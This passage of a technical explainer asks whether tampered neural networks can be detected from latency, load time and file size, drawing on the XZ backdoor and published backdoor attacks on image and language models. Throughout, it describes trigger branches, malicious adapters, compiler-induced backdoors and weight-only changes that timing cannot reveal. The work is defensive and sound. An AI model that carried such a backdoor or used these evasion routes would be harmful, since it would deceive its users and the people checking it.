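# Detecting tampered neural networks by their running time and size

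## Why might a modified model take longer to run?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", through a long series of arithmetic operations on learned numbers. Companies ship trained networks inside phone apps, cameras and cars, and an attacker who gets hold of one can alter it to give wrong answers when triggered. Some of these alterations add operations, which take time, memory and energy, so a defender might hope to detect the tampering by measuring these, an approach with a well-known precedent in ordinary software.

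On 29 March 2024, the software engineer Andres Freund reported that somebody had planted malicious code in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ Utils, a package of data-compression tools for Linux. The code reached sshd, the program that handles remote logins, because several Linux distributions link sshd to a library that depends on XZ. Freund's message to a security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), includes the timings. A login attempt under a made-up user name took 0.299 seconds before the infected library was installed and 0.807 seconds afterwards. The program making the attempt used 0.202 seconds of processor time in both runs, so the extra half second was spent on the server's side. Just starting sshd with the option -h took about 0.5 seconds with the malicious code active and about 0.01 seconds with it dormant. The slow step was a search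 through the tables of function names in memory.

Freund found the XZ backdoor largely by luck. Posting as andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*, on the Linux news site LWN, he corrected a commenter who had credited a slow login for the discovery. He had been quieting a machine for very fine timing tests when he saw sshd use a surprising amount of processor time on logins that failed at once. A profiler, which records where a program spends its time, pointed to the XZ library but could not identify the function. He then remembered an odd error message from a few weeks earlier. "Really required a lot of coincidences," he wrote. The malicious code also checked its environment and stayed inactive under some conditions, such as when a terminal setting was present, so Freund at first saw no slowdown when he started sshd by hand. He was not testing for tampering, and a detection rate can't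 be estimated from one chance discovery.

### The parts of a deployed model

A deployed model consists of a computational graph, weights, and the software and hardware that run them. The computational graph is the set of operations a network performs and the order in which data passes between them. The weights are the learned numbers that the operations use. For example, the documentation of ONNX, a common file format for models, represents the linear regression y = xA + c as a graph with two nodes, a matrix multiplication and an addition. The file can also store A and c as constants. A separate program, the runtime, reads the file and executes the nodes on whatever chip the device has.

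*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, describes how an attacker can target any of these parts. Poisoned training data or direct editing can change the weights without changing the graph. A change to the graph may add a branch, meaning extra operations beside the original ones, or reroute a connection. A compromised compiler or export tool can insert such a branch while translating the model for a device, so the source code still looks clean. Software inspection cannot detect a malicious circuit in the chip.

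Where the alteration sits affects whether retraining removes it. In an experiment reported in the survey, Langford and colleagues reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean images. Afterwards, an alteration in the graph still worked 96.2% of the time, while one in the weights worked less than 2% of the time.

### Backdoor and trigger

A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that alters its output when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that tells cats from dogs. The attacker wants it to answer "dog" with a probability of 0.99 whenever a red alert icon appears in the picture, and to answer as before when the icon is absent.

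Their attack adds a branch to a finished model without retraining it. The branch shrinks a copy of the input image to a fixed size and passes it to a trigger detector, a small network with 30,625 parameters. Common neural-network operations include no simple equivalent of a program's "if", so Li and colleagues built one from arithmetic. Write f for the original model's output, t for the output the attacker wants, and m for a mask that equals 1 when the detector finds the icon and 0 when it does not. The altered model then returns

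y = m × t + (1 − m) × f.

When m is 0, the first term vanishes and the user gets the original answer. But the device still has to compute m for every picture, whether or not the icon is present, and a defender might be able to detect this extra work by measuring running time. Li and colleagues reported an added latency of under 2 milliseconds, though their experiment tested how inconspicuous the attack is, not whether a defender could detect it by timing. Other designs are much slower. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), decoding the attacker's hidden message took up to 25.8 times as long as a normal run of the image classifier ResNet-18.

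### What a defender can measure

If a model has extra structure, a device needs more resources, such as time, to load and run it. The extra structure also takes storage, so file size is relevant too.

| Quantity | Meaning | Exact or noisy |
|---|---|---|
| File size | Bytes the model takes up in storage | Exact |
| Operation count | Arithmetic operations for one input of a given size | Exact, under a fixed counting rule |
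| Memory use | Working memory the model takes up while loading and running | Partly predictable; the rest depends on the runtime |
| Load time | Time a program needs to read the model and prepare it for its first input | Noisy |
| Latency | Time from giving the model an input to receiving its output | Noisy |
| Energy | Electrical energy the device spends on an input | Noisy |

A noisy quantity varies from run to run even when the model has not changed, while an exact one stays the same.

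Anyone who has the graph can calculate the operation count without running the model. For a convolution, a layer that slides a small grid of weights across an image, *FLOPs vs Real Work* (Barba Roque and Cruz, 2026) multiplies the two sides of the grid, the width and height of the image, the number of input channels, the number of output channels, and 2. A 3 by 3 grid on a 100 by 100 image, with 50 input channels and 100 output channels, therefore takes 900 million operations. *Pagoda* (2025) points out that a network's operation count is the same on any hardware.

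The operation count depends on the counting rule. While replicating an older study, Barba Roque and Cruz found that its published code left out the factor of 2. Counts from a chip's event counters can also differ from the number of mathematical operations in the source code, according to *Estimating GPU Roofline Arithmetic Intensity with Off-the-Shelf LLMs and Compiler Artifacts* (2026). A defender should therefore compare only counts from the same tool.

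A model's running time can vary even when the model has not changed. The sample output in Google's *Benchmark Interpreter API*, the guide to a tool for timing models on phones, lists 5.7 milliseconds to initialize a model, 18.5 for its first run and 14.6 on average for later runs. The first run took 27% longer than the later average, with the same model on the same phone. For models that write text, *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) distinguishes end-to-end latency, the time to complete the answer, from next-token latency, the time to produce each further piece of text. The chip's clock speed also affects running time, but in *DVFS-Aware DNN Inference on GPUs* (2025) it made little difference above a threshold, because memory speed had become the limit.

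Memory use can be only partly calculated from the model, and the rest has to be measured. The stored weights take up a predictable amount, but a runtime can save space by reusing the same memory for two intermediate results, as the ONNX documentation explains.

### From added structure to alarm

The reasoning being tested has several steps, each of which depends on an assumption. An alteration adds operations, which require extra work, and that work may take extra time. The model's running time is then compared with a baseline, a set of measurements of a copy known to be unmodified. An increase over the baseline that nothing else explains may mean tampering.

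A modification adds operations only if the attacker changed the model's structure. Changing only the values of existing weights leaves the number of operations the same, so there is no extra work for a timing test to detect.

The added operations must also run while the defender is measuring. They always do in the cat-and-dog example, but ONNX has an operator named If that evaluates a condition and then executes only one of two subgraphs. An attacker could use it to keep most of the added structure inactive until the trigger appears, much as the XZ code stayed inactive in a terminal. The device would still have to evaluate the condition each time. Compilers further weaken the link between added operations and running time by merging neighboring operations and removing unnecessary ones.

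The weakest assumption seems to be that more work takes more time, at least on fast graphics chips (GPUs). The main processor sends operations to the GPU one after another, and with small inputs the GPU finishes each before the next arrives. Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Framework Tax*, timed versions of the language model BERT that differed in width and depth. Wider layers required more arithmetic but did not increase latency when the model handled few inputs at once. Extra layers did increase latency, because the main processor must send each added operation separately. The GPU can have a lot of spare capacity. *TaxBreak* (2026) reports a case in which it was idle 59.2% of the time on a single input of 512 tokens (pieces of text), and 0.8% of the time on one of 8,192.

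Adding a branch to a network is more like adding depth than width, because it adds separate operations. The CPU has to dispatch these operations even when the GPU is idle, so some slowdown should still be visible even when the arithmetic itself adds no time.

How much an added operation slows a model depends on the chip. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), dispatching an operation took about 30 microseconds with either of two Nvidia GPUs, the H100 and the slower L4. The computation itself took about 10 microseconds on the H100 and 200 on the L4. Removing the gaps between operations cut a step of the model from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds on the H100, but only from 64.48 to 62.50 on the L4. These figures suggest that a few tiny added operations would be easier to detect on the H100, where dispatch is the bottleneck, than on the L4, where most dispatching happens while earlier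 computation is still running.

Running time also doesn't always rise with the number of operations. Barba Roque and Cruz timed single convolution layers on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. As they widened the input, time went up in jumps at particular widths. Layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of 4 ran 17–20% faster than the others. In one series with a constant operation count, time suddenly fell from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds. These effects matter mostly when an attacker resizes an existing layer, since an added branch leaves the original layers' dimensions unchanged. Still, they mean that extra operations can't be converted into extra milliseconds at a fixed rate.

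Finally, the suspect model has to be compared with a clean copy running on the same kind of device, with the same software and settings. Google lists the image classifier MobileNet at 23.9 milliseconds on a Pixel 3 phone and 14.0 on a Pixel 4, using four processor threads. On the phones' graphics chips, the Pixel 3 is faster, at 6.45 milliseconds compared with 9.0 on the Pixel 4. Both differences are larger than the time that Li and colleagues' branch adds. Freund's comparison was easier because he could measure fast and slow runs on one machine.

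### Three defenders

A developer who holds the model file can skip most of this chain. The developer can read the file size and operation count directly and compare the graph with the intended design node by node. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) proposed an early version of such a check for the training stage, in which an expert inspects and signs the graph, and the graph in use must then match the signed one exactly. A file hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, can show whether two copies are identical. Measuring running time adds little to this evidence. Childress and colleagues sort the methods for finding altered graphs into inspection of the graph, probing with inputs, explanation of outputs and formal proof. They do not include measuring the resources a model uses when it runs.

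Inspection can still miss a modification. In a user study by Langford and colleagues, which the survey cites, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an injected subgraph. The reviewed file may also differ from what runs, if a compiler adds the branch afterwards.

Tampering is harder to check for when the owner of a device can't open its model, as with a security camera whose maker has encrypted the model file. Li and colleagues recommend encryption as protection against attackers, but it also keeps the owner from inspecting the model. The owner can still choose the inputs, repeat them at will, stop other programs, and record latency and memory use, or measure energy with a power meter. Google's tool would give less noisy measurements, but it needs the model file, so the owner has to time the whole application from outside, including the camera and screen. The baseline would have to come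 from a second device of the same type that the owner has reason to trust. Measurements of time, memory and energy are probably most useful in this case, because the owner can't get the better evidence.

A customer who can only send queries to a remote service sees the answers and the response times, which include network delay and the wait behind other people's requests. Services also have good reason to process requests in batches. *ML Inference Scheduling with Predictable Latency* (2025) reports that larger batches raised the throughput of a light model such as ResNet-50 by more than 200%, but a larger batch typically takes longer to return, and jobs that share a GPU interfere with one another. The customer does not know which batch a query joined or which chip served it, and has no clean copy of the model on the same equipment for comparison. Sending the same queries every week might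 reveal a change in response time, but a busier service or a new chip would explain it just as well.

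## Which modifications add time or size, and how much?

Whether a modification costs anything to run depends mostly on which part of the model the attacker changed. Judging by how a device loads and runs a model, the main kinds should have these effects:

| Modification | File size | Load time | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed weights, same graph | Same | Same | Same |
| Other data written over part of the weights | Same | Longer if the app unpacks the data at start-up | Same |
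| Fine-tuning add-on, kept separate | Slightly larger | Slightly longer | Longer |
| Fine-tuning add-on, merged into the weights | Same | Same | Same |
| Added branch | Slightly larger | Slightly longer | Longer |
| Branch inserted by a compiler | Larger only after compilation | Slightly longer | Longer |
| Code added to the runtime | Same for the model file | Slightly longer | Longer |
| Smaller or compressed replacement | Smaller | Usually shorter | Usually shorter |

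Most measurements come from attack papers, which report running times for clean and altered models to show how little the attack slows the model. These overheads are not detection rates, because a defender who measures often enough might detect a slowdown that no user would notice. The attack papers mostly don't settle whether a defender could do so.

### Modifications with no running cost

When *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* appeared in 2022, the vast majority of published backdoor attacks changed a model's trained weights, which should not affect its running time.

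*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared the size and latency of clean and altered versions of the image classifier ResNet-18. The attack aimed to make the model mislabel one group of images, and it succeeded on 69% of them. Both files had the same 49 nodes and the same size, 42.65 MB. Their latency was indistinguishable at every batch size tested, and the paper concludes that timing alone is not a sufficient defense.

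The harm a change does has little to do with how much running time or size it adds. Rahaman and colleagues flipped 10 bits in a small test network with 11,642 weights, and its accuracy fell from 66% to 21%. The flips did not change the deployed graph.

Tampering can also add time during training, before the defender starts measuring. When Rahaman and colleagues altered weights through a malicious extension to the training software, each training step took 0.52 to 0.57 milliseconds longer. That delay does not appear in the finished model's running time.

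Even some changes to a model's structure add no time or size. Rahaman and colleagues gave ResNet-18 a second output that exposes an internal result of 512 numbers per image. They report that this adds no computation because the network computes those numbers anyway. Childress and colleagues describe an attack by Qi and colleagues that overwrote a few existing filters in a trained classifier. It worked more than 99% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and lowered normal accuracy by less than 2%. Because the new filters replaced old ones, the operation count should have stayed the same.

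If an attacker compromises the design process, there may be no clean model to compare against. Some developers let a program search for a good network design, and according to Childress and colleagues, an attacker can steer this search toward designs that contain a backdoor. Any extra structure is then part of the original model, so the baseline already includes the running time and size it adds.

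Compilation can also produce a backdoor without adding a branch. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes models that behave normally until an ordinary compiler introduces small numerical differences, which create the backdoor. In tests with six models, three compilers and two hardware configurations, the trigger worked every time after compilation, and behavior on clean inputs did not change. If rounding differences alone carry the backdoor, the compiled program has no extra operation that timing could detect. The paper also reports natural triggers of this kind in 31 of 100 real-world models.

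### Fine-tuning add-ons

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a new purpose. To save memory, developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter. Childress and colleagues list adapters among the newer places where an attacker could put a backdoor.

The cost of an adapter follows from its shape. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W with m rows and n columns. In LoRA, the most common design, the add-on consists of two thin matrices: A, with r rows and n columns, and B, with m rows and r columns, where r is small. If the developer keeps the add-on separate, the layer computes

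y = Wx + B(Ax).

A rank-r add-on to an m × n layer adds r(m + n) weights to the layer's mn. For m = n = 4,096 and r = 16, the add-on has 131,072 weights and the layer has 16.8 million, an increase of 0.8%. The amount of arithmetic grows by about the same proportion.

A developer can also merge the add-on into the layer by computing W′ = W + BA once and storing the result. W′ has the same dimensions as W, so the size and operation count return to their original values. Checking size or running time can therefore reveal a malicious adapter only while it is separate from the layer.

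On a fast GPU, a separate adapter may slow the model by much more than 0.8%. Each adapted matrix needs two more multiplications and an addition, so adapting two matrices in each of 32 layers adds 192 operations. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* measured about 30 microseconds to dispatch one operation on an H100, so dispatching the extra operations could add nearly 6 milliseconds per step if none of them merge or overlap. Optimized runtimes do merge operations, so the actual delay may be smaller. But many untampered models also run with separate adapters, so a defender would first have to know whether the model should have one.

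### Added branches

In 2021, Li and colleagues published the best-known timings of an added branch. They attached the same trigger detector to five image classifiers and compared the average processor time over 64 runs.

| Model | Parameters | Original (ms) | With branch (ms) | Increase (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 million | 28.7 | 29.6 | 0.9 |
| NASNetMobile | 5.3 million | 48.6 | 48.9 | 0.3 |
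| InceptionV3 | 23.9 million | 104.0 | 104.7 | 0.7 |
| ResNet50 | 25.6 million | 88.2 | 88.4 | 0.2 |
| VGG16 | 138.4 million | 191.7 | 193.0 | 1.3 |

The relative increase was largest for MobileNetV2, at 3.1%, and below 1% for the other four. Li and colleagues explain that MobileNetV2 is designed for speed, so it does less computation to begin with and the branch adds proportionally more. They call the added latency "almost unnoticeable", but they didn't try to detect it.

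These numbers are hard to use for planning a detection test because the table gives only averages. Without the spread between runs, we can't tell whether 0.2 milliseconds is a real difference. The pattern of increases suggests that they include some measurement error. The branch first shrinks every image to the same fixed size, so it should do about the same amount of computation in every model, yet it seems to add more than six times as much time in VGG16 as in ResNet50.

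Processor time also differs from the delay that the device's owner would observe. If the branch runs on an otherwise idle processor core, it adds processor time without delaying the answer.

An attacker has no obvious reason to use a larger and slower detector. Li and colleagues also retrained MobileNetV2, with 2.26 million parameters, as a trigger detector. In tests with the alert icon, it classified 84.7% of photographs correctly, compared with 93.5% for their small network, which has 30,625 parameters.

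Comparing answers might work better than comparing times for this branch. The detector sometimes mistakes an ordinary picture for one with the trigger, and the altered models lost between 0.9 and 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, or 18 to 28 correct answers. An owner with a clean copy could run both models on the same pictures and look at the ones where their answers differ.

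Some branches add far more time. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, the decoding step reads a digital signature out of the image and verifies it, which took up to 25.8 times as long as a run of ResNet-18. The maximum was with the signature scheme Dilithium2, whose signatures are 2,420 bytes long, compared with 64 bytes for the alternative, Ed25519. The ratio was lower for ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 because these larger networks take longer to run.

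The paper reports running times for the altered models with the backdoor activated, but the procedure tries to extract and verify a signature for every image, so clean images should be slow as well. According to the paper, decoding in parallel should reduce the delay, so the 25.8 figure describes an unoptimized prototype. The verifier contains a key and a fixed procedure instead of a large trained network, so it probably adds little to the file. In this case a defender would learn much more from running time than from file size.

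### Load time

In *MalModel*, Hua, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied phone apps whose model files hide malicious software. The hidden data replaces part of the stored weights, so it doesn't make the file larger. The altered models also have an added branch, a small network with four convolutional layers, that looks for a trigger. The app therefore needs extra time to unpack the hidden data and to run the branch on every image.

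The researchers measured both on a Redmi Note 9 Pro, an Android phone, with hidden programs of about 0.5 to 9.6 MB. Each figure is an average of 50 runs, and the ranges cover the different programs.

| Model | File size (MB) | Original load time (ms) | Altered load time (ms) | Original latency (ms) | Altered latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 4.73 | 44 | 240–931 | 56 | 61–70 |
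| MobileNetV2 | 13.9 | 151 | 378–2,125 | 147 | 161–163 |
| MobileNet | 16.4 | 168 | 393–2,574 | 145 | 152–158 |
| NASNetMobile | 22.3 | 253 | 535–4,679 | 351 | 356–368 |
| InceptionV3 | 91.8 | 734 | 1,007–7,629 | 524 | 531–563 |
| ResNet50 | 98.2 | 788 | 1,027–7,675 | 400 | 412–432 |

The largest increase in latency was 39 milliseconds (7%), on InceptionV3. Load time rose by at least 30% in every case, and with the largest program, ResNet50 took almost ten times as long to load as before.

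Hua and colleagues attribute the longer load time to the unpacking. The app goes through the altered layers once, when it starts, and reassembles the hidden data. More data means more work. After that, each image only has to pass through the small branch.

File size can't explain the delay. The original models loaded at 8 to 11 milliseconds per megabyte, so a branch the size of Li and colleagues' would add about 1 millisecond. On ResNet50, unpacking added about 330 to 850 milliseconds per megabyte of hidden data.

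The added load time was also fairly regular. For the six larger programs, it differed by less than 4% between ResNet50 and InceptionV3. The added latency was less consistent. On InceptionV3 it ranged from 7 to 39 milliseconds although the branch did the same job each time, which suggests considerable noise.

A delay of several seconds at start-up is the clearest signal among these measurements, and the owner of a locked device could check for it with a stopwatch. The timed version of the attack unpacked the data during loading, but the paper's general description puts this step after the trigger appears, in which case the app would start at close to its normal speed. Hua and colleagues also point out that several threads working in parallel would shorten the delay. None of the antivirus engines they tried flagged the altered apps, but they didn't test load time as a means of detection.

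A small model can hold only a limited amount of data. SqueezeNet's accuracy fell from 55.2% to 54.85% with a 2.09 MB program embedded in it, and to 0.95% with a 3.16 MB program. The longest load times for SqueezeNet therefore come from models that no longer work, and users of the app would notice that failure before the slower loading.

Both studies tested MobileNetV2. Li and colleagues' branch added 0.9 milliseconds, or 3%, while the branch on the phone added 14 to 16 milliseconds, or about 10%. Both the branch and the hardware differed, so it is unclear which caused the larger overhead. Still, the results show that an overhead reported in one paper is a poor guide to what a defender will see on another device.

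### File size and parameter count

Stored as four-byte numbers, the 30,625 parameters of Li and colleagues' branch take up 122,500 bytes, or about 0.12 MB. Whether that is a lot depends on the model that the branch is in:

| Host model | Parameters | Share added by 30,625 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 1.24 million | 2.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 million | 0.9% |
| ResNet50 | 25.6 million | 0.12% |
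| VGG16 | 138.4 million | 0.02% |
| Language model | 7 billion | 0.0004% |
| Language model | 70 billion | 0.00004% |

An addition of fixed size is less conspicuous in a larger model. Rahaman and colleagues report the same pattern for a much smaller branch of seven nodes that reads hidden information out of a model's weights. The branch takes up about 2.3 KB in every model, which is 0.0262% of the file for an 8.37 MB image classifier and 0.0000008% for the language model LLaMA-2 70B, at about 280 GB.

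The percentage matters less for file size than for latency, because file size can be measured exactly. A defender who knows the correct size of a 280 GB file to the byte will easily spot a difference of 2.3 KB, but one who knows only that the file should be about 280 GB won't notice a difference of even a hundred megabytes.

A branch's share of the parameters is also a poor predictor of its share of the time. In VGG16, Li and colleagues' branch makes up 0.02% of the parameters but accounted for 0.7% of the processor time. That share is about 30 times as large, though the exact factor is uncertain because the time difference is so small. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at many positions in an image, so it can do a lot of arithmetic with little storage. Most of VGG16's weights are in fully connected layers, which use each weight only once per image.

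Large language models make this gap wider. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a modification that checks the text for a trigger and, if it is present, adds a stored list of numbers to the output of one layer. In a model with 7 billion weights and layers 4,096 numbers wide, the list takes up about 16 KB. Adding it takes 4,096 operations per token, which is about 0.00003% of the around 14 billion operations, or two per weight, that the rest of the model needs.

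Dispatching the added operations might take longer than the arithmetic. If the modification needs five separate operations at 30 microseconds each, it adds 0.15 milliseconds, or 1% of the 14.83-millisecond step measured on the H100. That is small but perhaps detectable. The estimate assumes that the device dispatches every added operation separately, in every step. But a compiler could merge an added operation with a neighboring one, and a model might check the text only once, at the beginning.

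### Compilers and runtimes

A branch that a compromised compiler inserts, as in the ImpNet attack that Childress and colleagues describe, should take about as long to run as any other branch with the same operations. The original model file has the right size and graph, so the defender needs to compare the compiled model with a second copy that a trusted compiler has produced with the same settings. Comparing it with an uncompiled model would be useless, since compilation itself changes size and speed.

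A malicious runtime leaves the model file unchanged, so checking the file's hash doesn't detect it. Rahaman and colleagues describe one attack in which extra code in the runtime inspects each input and changes the model's scores when it finds a trigger. They report that this adds roughly 2 to 5 milliseconds per input.

An overhead of 2 to 5 milliseconds would add 20 to 50% to the running time of a model that normally takes 10 milliseconds, but at most 1% for one that takes 500 milliseconds. The table with this overhead does not list the clean model's latency, so the relative slowdown in the experiment is unclear. The overhead figure does not come from the paper's detection experiment.

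This is one of the few cases where a developer who has the model file could learn something by timing it, because the graph is clean and reading it node by node would not help. But the malicious code has to be somewhere on the device, and Rahaman and colleagues note that auditing the runtime's own files and start-up code could find it. A defender who can do that audit should probably start with it.

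### Replacement by a smaller model

An attacker can also replace the whole model. The replacement may well be faster than the original, and a check only for slowdowns would then miss it.

On the Redmi phone, replacing ResNet50 with MobileNetV2 cuts the time per image from 400 to 147 milliseconds, the file size from 98.2 to 13.9 MB, and the load time from 788 to 151 milliseconds. Accuracy drops from 68.95% to 65.3%, which a user might not notice without a systematic test. A backdoored MobileNetV2 would take 161 to 163 milliseconds per image, so it would still be more than twice as fast as ResNet50.

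These differences are much larger than those caused by an added branch, so a defender who checks for both increases and decreases should find a replacement easily. It is harder to judge a model that has been compressed. Storing the weights in fewer bytes shrinks the file and often makes the model faster, and these savings can exceed the time or size that an addition contributes. Normal or faster latency is therefore weak evidence that a model is intact, unless the file size and parameter count are also as expected.

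### Harmless changes in size

File size can be measured exactly, but the same model can have several correct sizes. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) examined 519 public repositories of models in the ONNX format. Many contained several quantized versions of one model, which store the weights with fewer bits. Even with only two kinds of quantization included, there were 1,680 different model files, or more than three per repository on average. According to the paper, third parties also frequently convert models to other formats or upload fine-tuned versions.

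Common reasons for an innocent difference in size include:

- Format conversion. Frameworks store the same weights and graph in different ways, and a converter may represent one operation as several.
- Quantization. Going from four bytes per weight to one shrinks MobileNetV2 from about 14 MB to 3.5 MB. The change is more than 80 times as large as Li and colleagues' branch.
- Metadata. A file can contain a description, a license or the names of layers, none of which affect the calculation.
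- Graph optimization. A tool may remove or merge operations, or store a result that the model would otherwise compute each time. The last of these can make the file larger and the model faster.

Quantization can add operations as well as save space. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* reports that 269 of 1,680 models let one user's input influence another user's output when a server processed both in the same batch. The cause was a standard ONNX operator that finds the smallest and largest values across the whole batch before quantizing the input. The models had an extra operation and a security flaw, apparently without an attacker adding either.

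Most of these changes affect the parameter count less than the file size. A weight counts as one parameter whether it takes up four bytes or one, and metadata doesn't affect the count. The count can still change somewhat, because quantization adds scaling factors and optimization can merge small layers into larger ones. On a small model like SqueezeNet, 30,625 unexplained parameters would still be worth investigating. On a model with billions of parameters, the count is only useful if the defender knows exactly which conversion tools produced the file and can repeat the conversion. A defender who repeats the conversion can then compare the two graphs and sets of weights directly, which would also reveal altered weights that measuring size or time can't detect.

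## What else changes the running time of a model?

In tests by Li, Hua and their colleagues, added branches slowed models by 0.2 to 39 milliseconds. An unmodified model's running time can vary by more than that, because it also depends on the chip, the software, the input and, for a remote service, the other users. Some of these causes produce random variation between runs, while others change the time of every run by about the same amount.

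Suppose a model takes w milliseconds under reference conditions. The time measured on run i is then

tᵢ = w + s + eᵢ,

where s is a lasting shift, such as that of a slow chip, and eᵢ is scatter that averages zero. The mean of many runs approaches w + s, so further measurements shrink the scatter and leave the shift untouched. If the baseline comes from a device with a different shift s′, the two means differ by s − s′ even when the models are identical. A defender who keeps measuring will only become more certain of a difference that has nothing to do with tampering.

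In *PRISM*, Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) timed matrix multiplications, the main operation in most neural networks, on Nvidia GPUs in Meta's data centers. When one typical GPU repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times, its running time varied by 0.98 to 6.46%, depending on the test. Across thousands of GPUs, more than 20,000 in all, the median times varied by 1.64 to 14.04%.

Some shifts in running time last only until the program restarts. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters*, Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues (2026) ran 17 versions of language models on one or two small desktop machines and launched the server three times for each configuration. The standard deviation between launches was typically 0.4% of the mean, both for throughput (tokens produced per second) and for the time between tokens. But throughput varied by more than 5%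 at 7 of 282 measurement points. At each of these points, two launches agreed within 0.4% and the third differed by 9 to 19%.

Each of those measurements lasted at least ten minutes, so averaging for longer within one launch would not have helped. The slower launches used less power without running hotter, which makes overheating an unlikely explanation. A defender should therefore restart the program several times instead of collecting all the timings in one launch.

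### Warm-up, clock speed and heat

The first run of a model is often slow because the runtime has to reserve memory and prepare its operations. Including the slow first run from Google's sample output in an average of ten runs would raise the average by 0.39 milliseconds, more than Li and colleagues' branch added to ResNet50. Discarding the early runs avoids this error. Bhimani and colleagues kept the server busy for at least two minutes before they recorded anything.

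Clock speed can have a much larger effect. To save energy, an operating system slows down an idle processor and speeds it up under load. *Enabling DVFS Side-Channel Attacks for Neural Network Fingerprinting in Edge Inference Services* (Malan, Peluso and colleagues, 2023) studied this on two small computers. The processor of the Raspberry Pi 4 runs at 600 MHz to 1.5 GHz, and that of the Nvidia Jetson TX2 at 345 MHz to 2.035 GHz. If running time were inversely proportional to clock speed, the same model could take 2.5 times as long at the lowest setting as at the highest on the Pi, and 5.9 times as long on the TX2. The real difference is probably smaller, because memory does not slow down with the processor.

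The clock speed depends partly on how the defender runs the test. When Malan and colleagues sent requests without a break, the TX2 rose to its highest speed and stayed there for each of three networks of very different sizes. Pauses of 5 to 100 milliseconds between requests left the processor idle part of the time, so the operating system set lower speeds. The pattern of speeds differed enough between networks for a classifier to identify which of 12 was running, with an average accuracy of 98.7% on the Pi and 92.4% on the TX2.

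That experiment was an attack on secret model designs, but it has two consequences for timing tests. The processor may run at a lower clock speed, and so take longer per picture, when an owner shows a camera one picture per second than when pictures arrive continuously. A model with an added branch also keeps the processor slightly busier, which could raise the clock speed a step and cancel some of the slowdown the branch causes. Sending requests without pauses avoids both problems, as does fixing the clock speed on devices that allow it.

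Heat affects running time mostly by changing the clock speed. A chip under load warms up, and its control software lowers the clock speed to stay within temperature and power limits. Golden and colleagues logged the reasons for clock changes while one GPU repeated a multiplication, and thermal limits accounted for 76% of them. Successive runs happen at nearly the same temperature, so their delays are not independent, and twenty runs on a hot phone may all be slow. It helps to let the temperature settle before timing. If both models run on one device, it also helps to alternate between the suspect and the clean copy so that both run under the same conditions.

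Other programs compete with the model for processor cores and memory. If four equally busy programs share one core, each gets about a quarter of its time, so a run takes roughly four times as long from start to finish. Li and colleagues used processor time, which excludes the waiting, but programs can still slow one another by displacing data from the chip's fast memory. Averaging over repeated runs evens out brief interruptions but not the effect of a background service that runs all day.

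### Differences between chips sold as identical

Two chips of the same design are never physically identical. Small manufacturing differences affect how much power each chip needs at a given speed, so one chip can run faster than another under the same power limit.

Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, collected more than 18,800 hours of data from five large computing clusters and tested over 90% of the GPUs in each. Although they discarded a warm-up run and let no other job share the GPUs, the time to multiply two large matrices varied by 7 to 9% among GPUs in the same cluster, excluding outliers. The slowest outlier took 1.5 times as long as the median GPU.

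The variation depended heavily on the task. It was 22% for training ResNet-50, 8% for training the language model BERT and 1% for PageRank, which analyzes networks of links and whose speed depends mainly on memory. On one cluster, running time was almost perfectly correlated with clock speed (−0.97) but only loosely with temperature (0.46), and GPUs at the same temperature differed by up to 10%. Fixing the clock speed may not remove the variation, since Sinha and colleagues saw similar variation on a cluster of 12 GPUs where they could set clock speed and power themselves.

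*PAL* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that slow GPUs stay slow across days of the week and times of day. GPUs of the same type can also react differently to load. In *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement* (2025), four A100s in one machine took different amounts of time to change clock speed.

More recent measurements cover the use of finished models as well as training. In *GEM*, Wawdhane, Kumar and Das (2026) ran a language model with 7 billion weights on 128 Nvidia L40 GPUs. The fastest GPU produced 27.7% more tokens per second than the slowest. Over a week of observation, the gap among eight GPUs in one machine was 7.7%. This gap widened when the GPUs processed more requests at once, which Wawdhane and colleagues attribute to higher power use, but the same GPUs were fastest and slowest at every batch size.

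The type of chip may matter too. Wawdhane and colleagues report a spread of 15.86% in the time per token on L40s and 1.44% on Amazon's Trainium chips. However, they used a different language model and batch size on each, so the chips may not explain the whole difference.

This variation between chips is a serious obstacle for the owner of a locked camera, who has to take the baseline from a second device. ResNet50 had a latency of 400 milliseconds on Hua and colleagues' phone, so an 8% difference between chips would change it by 32 milliseconds, which equals the largest increase they measured for this model after adding a branch. The variation may well be larger or smaller in phones and cameras than in data-center GPUs under full load. Sinha and colleagues cite earlier work that found effects of up to 20% on ordinary processors in supercomputers, so the problem is not confined to GPUs.

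A device's own earlier measurements make a better baseline, if nobody had tampered with the device before they were taken. If the device can run other software, the owner could also time a known program on both devices and correct for the difference. That program would have to put a similar load on the chip to the model's. A program like PageRank, which varies by 1%, would be useless for correcting a task that varies by 22%.

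### Updates, automatic choices and compilers

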